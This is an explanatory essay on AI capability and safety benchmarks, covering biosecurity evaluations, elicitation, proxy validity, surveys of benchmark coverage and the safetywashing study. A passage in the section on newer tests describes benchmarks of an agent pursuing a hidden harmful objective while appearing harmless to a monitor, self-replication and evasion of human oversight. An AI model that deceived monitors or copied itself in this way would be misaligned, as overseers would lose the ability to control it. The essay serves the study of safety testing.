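# Capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks for AI systems, and why the measurement of dangerous capabilities lags

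## What capability, safety and dangerous-capability tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to different models and score the same way each time. Capability benchmarks measure how well a model does something useful, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software. Safety benchmarks have the same form but measure harmful behaviour, potential for harm or resistance to misuse. When a company releases a model, it often publishes both kinds of results in a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards. Companies report capability results far more consistently than safety results. This gap matters a good deal in biology and chemistry, where advice that fixes a student's failed experiment could in principle also help someone who wants to do serious harm.

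### How a benchmark works

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. One of its examples is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only for answers that equal the correct one. Each problem is called an item, and the model's score is the share of items it gets right.

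Exact-match scoring suits arithmetic, but open-ended work needs a marking scheme. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes one for 750 research tasks written by scientists with industry experience. Each task has its own rubric, with an average of 25 criteria, and a model passes a task when it reaches 70% on the rubric. OpenAI reports both the pass rate and an average score that gives partial credit. GPT-Rosalind, the company's life-science model, passed 36.1% of the tasks, but on 109 tasks it passed less than a fifth of the time and still earned at least half the credit. A researcher who needs an answer to use directly will care about the pass rate, but someone worried about misuse might care more about partial credit, since an incomplete answer can still help a malicious user.

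Judging whether 36.1% is a good score requires a comparison. One is with an earlier model, GPT-5.5, which passed 25.7%. Another can be with an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same test. SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares the model's scores with those of PhD-level experts. Only 32.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Comparisons also become less useful when a benchmark reaches saturation, meaning that models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI judged LifeSciBench to be far from that point in June 2026.

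A benchmark's items and scoring stay fixed, so outsiders can run the same test on rival models or check a developer's reported score. In *Benchmarking*, written for the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, Allueva y Álava (2026) argues that without standard tests for biomedical AI, scientists cannot compare models properly, reproduce findings or tell whether a prediction reflects real biological insight. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also describes benchmarks as easy to repeat and comparable across models.

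A shared benchmark is worth having because outsiders can see its questions, which is often possible for a mathematics test. But a question about dangerous biology may be an information hazard, a risk that arises from publishing true information, because the question or its answer could teach a reader something harmful. The makers of such a test then have to give up some of that openness.

### Ability, potential harm and refusal

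Tests can measure what a model can do, what harm it could enable or whether it refuses to help, and these are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a guild of stage magicians regards the exposure of its tricks as a grave harm. A developer gives its model 100 tasks in stagecraft, such as devising a card routine for a children's party, and the model does 95 well. Testers then switch off the model's safeguards, describe 100 of the guild's tricks as the audience sees them, and ask how each one works. The model explains 90 correctly. Finally, the testers switch the safeguards back on and send 100 requests from a made-up rival who wants to ruin the guild, and the model declines them all.

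These results are consistent. The model needs largely the same knowledge to invent a trick as to expose one, and refusing a request does not remove that knowledge. If someone later got past the refusals, the 90 would be the relevant figure.

The stagecraft tasks are a capability benchmark. The questions about the guild's secrets are a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model has knowledge or skill that could help cause severe harm, regardless of whether it would agree to help. The rival's requests are a safeguard test, which measures whether the model refuses harmful requests or the filters around it block them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes a biological example, in which testers check how well safeguards keep a model from providing information useful for creating new pathogens. *Model evaluation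 for extreme risks*, which argued for this kind of testing, makes a slightly different distinction, between dangerous-capability evaluations and "alignment evaluations" of a model's propensity to use its capabilities for harm. Refusal is only part of that propensity, because a model acting on its own could do damage that nobody requested.

The magicians' testers had to switch off the safeguards for their second test because a model that refuses every question scores zero even if it could answer them. Real testers do this too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several variants of one underlying model, ranging from one with full production safeguards to one with no biological safeguards. Using these variants let the testers report capability and refusals separately.

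A dangerous-capability evaluation is technically a capability test. It has items, a metric and often an expert baseline, and the testers want the model to perform as well as it can. The only difference is that a higher score is bad news. A developer can advertise a ten-point gain on a mathematics benchmark, but may have to strengthen safeguards or delay a release after the same gain on a test of weapons-relevant knowledge.

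Test scores depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Poor elicitation on a mathematics benchmark makes a company's product look less capable than it is, while on a dangerous-capability evaluation it makes the product look safer. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, teaches that dangerous-capability evaluations give upper bounds on potential risk. This is a useful way to think of them, but the bound is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. After good elicitation, a low score is rule-out evidence, meaning that it supports the claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but it gives that claim very little support if the testers made little effort.

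Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two experts in pandemic science tried to draw sensitive ideas about biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They found the model weak at producing novel ones. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful insights. The experts kept their prompts minimal and open-ended to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge at an early stage. Their finding is therefore decent evidence about that kind of adversary, but much weaker evidence about a skilled one who keeps trying.

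A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability must still decide whether to apply safeguards. In its 2025 system card for *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI reported that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, the company's threshold for "High" capability. It treated the model as High anyway, as a precaution, and activated the associated safeguards.

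### An open test close to the restricted ones

On 6 November 2026, OpenAI published BioBasicsBench, an openly described capability benchmark on a subject close to that of the restricted biosecurity tests. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* presents 100 routine tasks from wet labs, where scientists run experiments with biological samples. OpenAI says it aims to speed up biological research. It argues that existing benchmarks use charts and images that scientists picked for their papers, and so may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists see in an ordinary week.

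OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, built the tasks from real experiments, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese-language report on AI in the laboratory. The model receives raw material such as images of gels (which separate DNA or protein fragments by size), photographs of bacterial colonies on a plate, or instrument readings. It must interpret this material, notice errors and judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion. With a setting that allows extra reasoning on each task, GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's strongest model, earned an average of 66.7% of the available points, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

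In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly saw that a gel contained two patterns of bands but matched them to the wrong samples and picked the wrong colony. When counting colonies in another task, it missed some and counted some empty spots, and its total was about 12% above the reference value. OpenAI cautions that the higher score does not make the model's judgement reliable in a laboratory.

None of these tasks is hazardous. But reading a result correctly and working out why an experiment failed are general laboratory skills, and biosecurity tests measure them too. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, asks troubleshooting questions in virology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists medicinal chemistry and genomics under "Beneficial Capability Evaluations", and tests named TroubleshootingBench and ProtocolQA under "Preparedness", OpenAI's term for its work on severe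 risks. Safeguards have a separate section, as they do in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A test of laboratory troubleshooting could plausibly go under either of the first two headings.

The 23-point rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is good news for a biologist who needs help interpreting a gel. A biosecurity analyst could take it as a sign that models are getting better at practical help in general, including help for people who intend harm. But it would be a weak sign, because the tasks contain nothing specific to dangerous organisms and interpreting an image is a small part of carrying out a project.

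### From a score to a claim

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) treats AI safety evaluations as experiments and applies two questions that Batalis's graduate-school journal club asked about every paper: "What did we actually measure? What claims does that support?" She gives an example from biochemistry, in which a study finds less of a protein in cells after a treatment. Because the study measured only the amount of protein, it cannot show whether the cells are making less of it or breaking it down faster.

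Batalis's example for AI is the capital of Laos. Many people cannot name it unprompted, but nearly everyone could pick it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane, some of them purely by elimination. Choosing an answer from a list and producing it are different abilities, and a multiple-choice score is direct evidence only of the first. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 40.0% of the benchmarks used multiple choice for at least some items. Batalis gives a similar example from biosecurity. A model's ability to spot errors that testers have planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help a user whose own experiment has failed. She does not think this makes the evaluations bad; a well-run test can still measure the narrower ability.

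Planted errors are a proxy, a safe, measurable stand-in for a hazardous ability that testers cannot examine directly. Almost all biosecurity testing depends on proxies. In another evaluation from the GPT-6.2 system card that Turner quotes, the model had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on three harmless organisms that stood in for dangerous ones. OpenAI added that it does not yet have even an indicative threshold for "concerning uplift" on this test.

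A proxy's quality depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows the idea from social science. A capability is a construct, a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Researchers can still check indirectly whether a test measures it. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together, and they should track one another more closely than they track scores on tests of something else. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered evidence of construct validity. They also note that alignment benchmarks often target phenomena with contested definitions, such as "harmlessness", so a safety test's validity can be in doubt before anyone writes its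 first item.

A proxy test, such as a simulation, can badly overestimate a model's ability. For AISLE, a benchmark released in November 2026, researchers connected seven models to automated laboratories, where the models had to find recipes for solutions, such as a mixture of a given colour. DeepTech reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 at this kind of optimisation in simulation and 16.46 with real equipment. Researchers could measure this gap because coloured liquids are harmless, but they cannot responsibly run the real version of a test that involves a dangerous pathogen, so the size of the error there remains unknown.

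The forum post *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* criticizes most biology benchmarks for still measuring what models know rather than what they can do. One remedy is the agentic test, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task of many steps instead of answering a question. But agentic tests don't measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. Measuring uplift requires human participants, some with the model and some without.

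Expert-level scores do not show how much a model would help a novice. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A researcher writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) recalls that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them. The researcher later tested this in a randomised trial and afterwards wanted more studies of that depth, but acknowledged that they often do not fit into a commercial model's release schedule.

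## Counting the gap: what developers report and what benchmarks cover

The claim that safety measurement lags behind capability measurement could mean that too few safety benchmarks exist, that the existing ones test the wrong harms, or that developers test for safety but don't publish the results. These problems need different remedies, because a new benchmark doesn't make developers publish their results, and fuller reporting helps little if the tests miss the harms that matter. Three recent surveys quantified the gap, each by counting something different.

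### What developers publish

*Responsible AI* (2026) is a chapter of the AI Index, the annual report of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Two of the chapter's tables cover the same seven models. One lists nine capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and SWE-bench Verified (software repair), and shows which ones each developer reported. The other does the same for nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, a category in which Stanford HAI includes safety, fairness, privacy and several other qualities.

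| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven (of 63) | 36 | 5 |

The ticks fill 57% of the capability cells and 8% of the responsible AI cells. Stanford HAI writes in its summary that "almost all" leading developers report results on capability benchmarks. This slightly overstates how widespread reporting is, since three models account for 24 of the 36 ticks.

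The row for Grok 4.1 should not be completely empty. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results for three of the nine responsible-AI benchmarks: WMDP (public multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology, chemistry and hacking), Cybench (hacking challenges) and MakeMeSay (whether a model can manipulate another into saying a codeword). The responsible-AI total should therefore be at least 8 of 63, or 13%. The card gives no results for the nine capability benchmarks, so it covers more responsible-AI benchmarks than capability benchmarks. This error casts some doubt on the other rows, but even if Stanford HAI had missed three results for each of the other six models, the corrected total would be 26, still well short of 36.

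The nine responsible-AI benchmarks measure different things. BBQ tests for social bias and SimpleQA for factual accuracy. HarmBench and StrongREJECT test safeguards, while Cybench and WMDP are closer to dangerous-capability evaluations. Only WMDP measures knowledge relevant to biological or chemical weapons, so a developer could report the other eight and publish nothing about what its model knows in this area. The table omits five other biology tests that xAI reported for Grok 4.1, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

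Stanford HAI cautions that empty cells do not necessarily mean neglect. Developers run internal evaluations, test alignment and do red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. But they rarely disclose this work through a common set of benchmarks that would let outsiders compare results. Public evaluators such as Epoch and Artificial Analysis do not supply the missing results, because they mostly test reasoning, coding and mathematics.

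According to Stanford HAI, the gap exists partly because qualities such as fairness depend on context, so a metric that suits a hiring tool may not suit clinical diagnosis. Refusals and resistance to attack are easier to test uniformly, but developers vary widely in whether and how they report them. The argument from context is convincing for bias but much less so for WMDP, whose multiple-choice questions are about as easy to run as MMLU's. Developers may have moved on to harder tests or may prefer not to advertise their WMDP scores, but the table doesn't show their reasons.

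Stanford HAI also cites a broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose, from training data to effects on society. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the fall as a deterioration, and some of it clearly is. For instance, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

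Wan and colleagues also revised the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. They gathered the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted a report, often with facts it had never published before. The new companies don't explain the whole drop, because six returning companies scored lower than the year before, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral). It is hard to say how much of the rest of the drop comes from the new indicators.

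The fall from 58 to 40 is poor evidence about safety testing. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release. Companies tend to disclose evaluations of both capabilities and risks, but their reports usually lack the detail an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test questions.

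The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), is more useful here because it scored capabilities and risks separately. On average, ten developers satisfied 62% of the capability indicators, 24% of the risk indicators and 26% of the mitigation indicators. The risk indicators included whether a developer had tested for malicious uses before release and whether outside parties had also evaluated risks. The gap was large, but these figures are from 2023, and later revisions to the indicators make it difficult to say whether it has narrowed.

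### Many safety benchmarks, mostly of one kind

Developers that want to report more safety results have many benchmarks to choose from. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and coded each by hand for the kinds of risk it covers, how it quantifies risk and how it connects its scores to the world outside the test.

The comparison of coverage uses a grid from risk management that sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test risks that their makers defined in advance, such as bias or compliance with a fixed list of harmful prompts. Another 33 test for new instances of a familiar problem, for example by generating variations on known attacks. Five cover failures that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers seldom examine,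 such as poor performance on data unlike the training data. Only two test for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

Some of this imbalance comes from the format. A benchmark's tasks are fixed, so its makers have to decide beforehand what to look for. Known risks can still be very serious. Experts have long worried about help with biological weapons, and a good test of it would probably be counted among the 170.

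Scoring is a bigger problem. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. If two models each fail 5 items out of 100, one by producing insults and the other by explaining how to make a poison, both score 95%. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with something like prior research or an industry standard. The other 22 use their makers' judgement or labels from a language model, or give no reason.

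Most of the benchmarks are also simpler than real use. In 143 of them, the model gives one reply to one message, whereas a person seeking dangerous help could ask follow-up questions for hours. Only 72 include a statement of which risks they leave out.

Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative rather than precise. Their definition of safety is broad enough to include MEDFAIR, a test of fairness in medical AI, so the total of 210 does not show how many benchmarks concern weapons. They also did not code capability benchmarks in the same way, so their results do not show whether safety benchmarks are worse than capability benchmarks. The review by Bean and colleagues showed that one problem, weak statistics, is common to the whole field.

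### From a refusal rate to an estimate of exposure

A refusal rate does not show how often users will receive a harmful answer, because some harmful requests are much more common than others. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The part in brackets is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Prevalence is the share of real queries in the category. Multiplying them gives a rough estimate of how often a query is both harmful and answered. The worked example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

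| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Result from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93 × 10⁻² | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻³ |

Two of the printed results do not match the formula. For violence and extremism, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, but the printed figure is 0.0115. For sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 0.0090, but the printed figure is 0.0012. Swapping the two printed figures would bring each within 30% of the correct value, so they may have been printed in the wrong rows.

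The error changes the ranking. With the correct figures, sexual content is the most frequent exposure, at about 9,000 answered requests per million queries, compared with about 1,500 for violence and extremism. Yu and colleagues repeat the wrong figure for violence in their text when they compare it with the figure for hate and toxicity. The printed figures for those two categories differ by a factor of more than 160, but the correct factor is about 22.

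Their general point still holds after the correction. Estimated exposure varies by a factor of about 800 across the four categories, although all four refusal rates are above 80%. Part of that spread comes from seemingly small differences in the refusal rates. A model that refuses 80.6% of requests answers almost nine times as many as one that refuses 97.8%.

The formula suits common harms much better than rare, catastrophic ones. Suppose a hypothetical category accounts for one query in ten million, and a model refuses 95% of those queries. The calibrated frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁹, thousands of times lower than anything in the table. A platform that handled a billion queries would still answer about five of these requests, and if they concerned a dangerous pathogen, one good answer could be too many. The formula has no term for severity, nor does it account for the fact that a determined person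 will try again after a refusal. Ordinary conversations are also a poor guide to requests that most people almost never make.

Yu and colleagues do consider severity in a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave responses below the "Good" standard 12.5% of the time. Despite these equal rates, the estimate of potential harm, which also accounts for severity and the number of users, was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because its assumed platform share was 59%, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 5.

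### Six general benchmarks and the EU's list

Whether benchmarks cover the right harms depends on whose list of harms one uses. The European Union has an official list. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". The European Commission lets these providers rely on the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice to comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the final version of that chapter. The chapter's drafters say in *AI Act Documents* that they wrote it assuming only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties.

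The Code lists 13 capabilities for providers to assess. Three directly concern misuse: offensive hacking, manipulation, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Five concern loss of control: a model's autonomy, its reasoning about itself, evasion of human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research. The other five are more general: long-term planning, learning new tasks, handling several media, using tools and controlling physical systems. The Code also lists nine "propensities", or tendencies, such as hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), discriminatory bias and lawlessness.

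*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counted how many benchmark questions address each item on these lists. It used 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. MMLU supplied 115,700 of them and BBQ 58,492. The rest came from CommonsenseQA, Big Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts).

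Labelling that many questions by hand was impractical, so Prandi and colleagues used a language model to label them. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, marking every capability and propensity each one tests. Two or more experts independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and the team resolved disagreements by discussion. Three language models then labelled the same 597 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini then labelled the whole collection.

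It found 104,640 questions that test hallucination and 56,249 that test bias, but only 31 on offensive hacking and 17 on CBRN. None tested evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone cannot provide the evidence the Code requires.

The zeros are believable, but largely because of which benchmarks the team chose. Nobody would expect a test of common sense or social bias to measure whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Prandi and colleagues based their selection on the benchmarks that five large developers cite. Their own table shows OpenAI and Anthropic both using tests from SecureBio, which bear directly on the Code's CBRN item. The collection leaves those tests out but includes CommonsenseQA, which also had two users. It also leaves out WMDP, which dates from 2024 and would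 have raised the count of 17 considerably.

Prandi and colleagues defend their choice by saying they wanted to examine the evidence that developers most often make public. They add that specialised evaluations by outside organisations are often confidential and play no part in standardised public accountability. This argument is reasonable for private evaluations, but less so for tests that developers name in their own reports.

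The validation also leaves Gemini's accuracy on rare labels almost untested. If only 17 of 194,955 questions concern CBRN, a sample of 597 has roughly a 5% chance of containing even one of them, so the kappa values show only that Gemini recognises common labels. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps in coverage are too large for moderate labelling errors to matter. They are probably right where the count is zero, given the material.

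Some of the larger counts look doubtful. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is an odd label for questions in an academic exam. It also labelled 1,852 as tests of hallucination and 1,855 as tests of reliability, so it may well have given all three labels to mostly the same questions. Those labels inflate the coverage of CBRN risk, which Prandi and colleagues put at 3,396 questions, or 1.7% of the total. Only 17 of these test CBRN capability itself. The labelling therefore overstates how relevant these six benchmarks are to weapons, although the choice of benchmarks overstates the gap in the field as a whole.

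### Newer tests of oversight, replication and systemic risk

Specialised tests exist for at least two of the three capabilities for which the survey by Prandi and colleagues (2025) found no questions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks that test whether AI agents, models that act through tools, behave safely. Six focus on autonomy and human control. RepliBench has 86 tasks on skills a model would need to replicate itself. SHADE-Arena gives an agent a hidden harmful objective and measures whether the agent can complete that objective while appearing harmless to a monitor. RepliBench and SHADE-Arena both date from 2025, so the survey's zero counts did not describe the whole field well even in the year it appeared.

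The ten risks that Li and colleagues track do not include automated AI research, but developers have started to report on something close to it. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on "R&D Enablement", along with sections on hacking and on biology and chemistry.

A list of benchmarks can make a risk look better covered than it is. All six autonomy benchmarks run in sandboxes, which are artificial environments cut off from real systems. Five of the six measure only unsafe behaviour, not whether the agent is still useful, so a model that refused every task could look perfectly safe. The catalogue also has a weakness, because one author assigned its risk categories and only language models checked them.

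Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks and compared the rankings. One benchmark covered harmful requests, two covered malicious instructions hidden in data, and one covered pressure to break rules in pursuit of a target. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.10. Unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 94% of the time (p = 0.94). Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks address different problems, but a developer that reports only one gives readers little idea of how its model would rank on the others.

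In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) start from the EU Code and look for existing benchmarks that fit it. Their EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index draws 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and sorts them under the Code's four systemic risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They tested 18 models on reworded versions of each item and on versions set in a simulated deployment. The original wording does not count towards the score because a model may have seen it in training.

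Users of the dashboard can switch between an average score and a worst-case score, which keeps only a model's lowest result on each item. The worst-case score is the better guide for harms where a single bad answer matters. Switching to it lowers Claude Sonnet 5's score from about 88 to 73 and Llama 3.1 8B's from about 72 to 36.

Users can also decide how much a model's general capability counts against it by picking a weight w between 0 and 1. The combined score is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is the safety score and c is the model's result on a general intelligence index. A hypothetical model with s = 80 and c = 60 scores 80 when w is 0, about 57 when w is 0.5 and 40 when w is 1. Trying different weights is useful because it shows how much the rating depends on them. But general intelligence is a rough stand-in for dangerous ability, and a model could do well on the index without knowing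 much virology.

Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is still uneven. Of the 12,039 responses that both of their AI judges graded, 6,605 concerned manipulation and 550 concerned loss of control, although fixed rules score some of the other items. Readers may also overestimate what the index measures. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

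### Number, coverage or reporting

None of these surveys shows a shortage of safety benchmarks. Yu and colleagues found 210, Li and colleagues found 40 for agents alone, and neither group counted capability benchmarks for comparison. The review by Yu and colleagues is better evidence of a gap in coverage and of crude scoring for the risks that are covered. Prandi and colleagues support a narrower claim, that general benchmarks such as MMLU cannot show whether a model poses the systemic risks in the EU Code. The AI Index tables are evidence of a gap in reporting on shared benchmarks, and that gap remains wide after the correction for Grok 4.1.

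Restricted biosecurity tests hardly appear in any of these counts. A developer that commissions one and publishes the score gets no mark for it in the AI Index tables, and Prandi and colleagues left such tests out of their collection. The surveys therefore cannot show whether developers fail to measure dangerous biological capabilities or measure them with tests the surveys left out.

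## The safetywashing study: when a safety score follows general capability

The number of safety benchmarks is a poor guide to safety testing if many of them measure the same thing as capability benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) was the first large test of whether they do. The term means presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety, which a company can do without lying. For example, a larger model answers more factual questions correctly, which raises its score on a truthfulness benchmark, and the company reports that the model has become safer. Researchers have a similar incentive when they apply for safety grants.

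### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues started by making two tables of benchmark scores, one for 26 chat models and one for 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each table had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions). All the models in the main analysis had downloadable weights.

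They then reduced each table to one capability score per model. First they rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights, the score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score captured about 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models, so a model that did well on one capability benchmark usually did well on the others.

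Finally, the team compared the capability score with each safety benchmark. They flipped scores where necessary so that a higher number always meant a safer model, then calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

This example applies the procedure to five invented models, using two capability benchmarks and three safety tests. The hazard score is 100 minus a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge.

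| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Myths quiz | Refusals | Hazard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20 | 44 | −1.67 | 35 | 70 | 72 |
| Birch | 30 | 40 | −1.34 | 45 | 95 | 67 |
| Cedar | 40 | 60 | 0.00 | 42 | 60 | 55 |
| Elm | 50 | 70 | 0.92 | 60 | 85 | 48 |
| Fir | 60 | 86 | 2.09 | 75 | 80 | 30 |

Elm is 0.71 standard deviations above average in maths and 0.59 above average in reading. With only two benchmarks that rise together, each has a weight of 1/√2, so Elm's capability score is (0.71 + 0.59)/√2, or 0.92. With 12 benchmarks, the ones that move most closely with the rest count for more.

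When no scores are tied, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The myths quiz puts the models in the same order as the capability score, except that Birch and Cedar swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. The correlation is 0.1 for refusals and −1 for the hazard score.

Suppose Elm's developer releases Fir and announces a 15-point gain on the myths quiz. The gain is real, but a model with Fir's maths and reading scores would probably have achieved that gain without any safety work. The refusal rate is more informative because capability hardly predicts it.

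### Results by area

For comparison, Ren and colleagues point out that scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. The capability benchmarks in their study correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. They called any correlation below 0.40 low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
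|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 0.62 |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS (moral judgements) | 0.82 |
| | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| | BBQ, questions with a stated answer | 0.77 |
| | CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 0.29 |
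| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96* |
| | Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.20* |
| Robustness | ANLI (deliberately tricky text) | 0.82 |
| | Three sets of jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Weaponisation | WMDP, biology | −0.88 |
| | WMDP, chemistry | −0.81 |
| | WMDP, hacking | −0.86 |

*Correlation with accuracy on MMLU instead of the capability score.

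Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general capability. A benchmark's area is a poor guide to whether it does. In robustness, for example, more capable models do better on ANLI but slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's refusals. The two halves of BBQ also give opposite results. The half with stated answers is a reading test that BBQ's creators included only for comparison with the ambiguous half, but Google DeepMind used the half with stated answers as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

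Calibration shows most clearly how a safety score can follow general capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The Brier score is used to test calibration, but it adds a second term to the calibration error, p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers at a given confidence. This term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets a better score even though both are equally well calibrated. The root-mean-square calibration error leaves that term out, and its correlation with accuracy is only 0.20.

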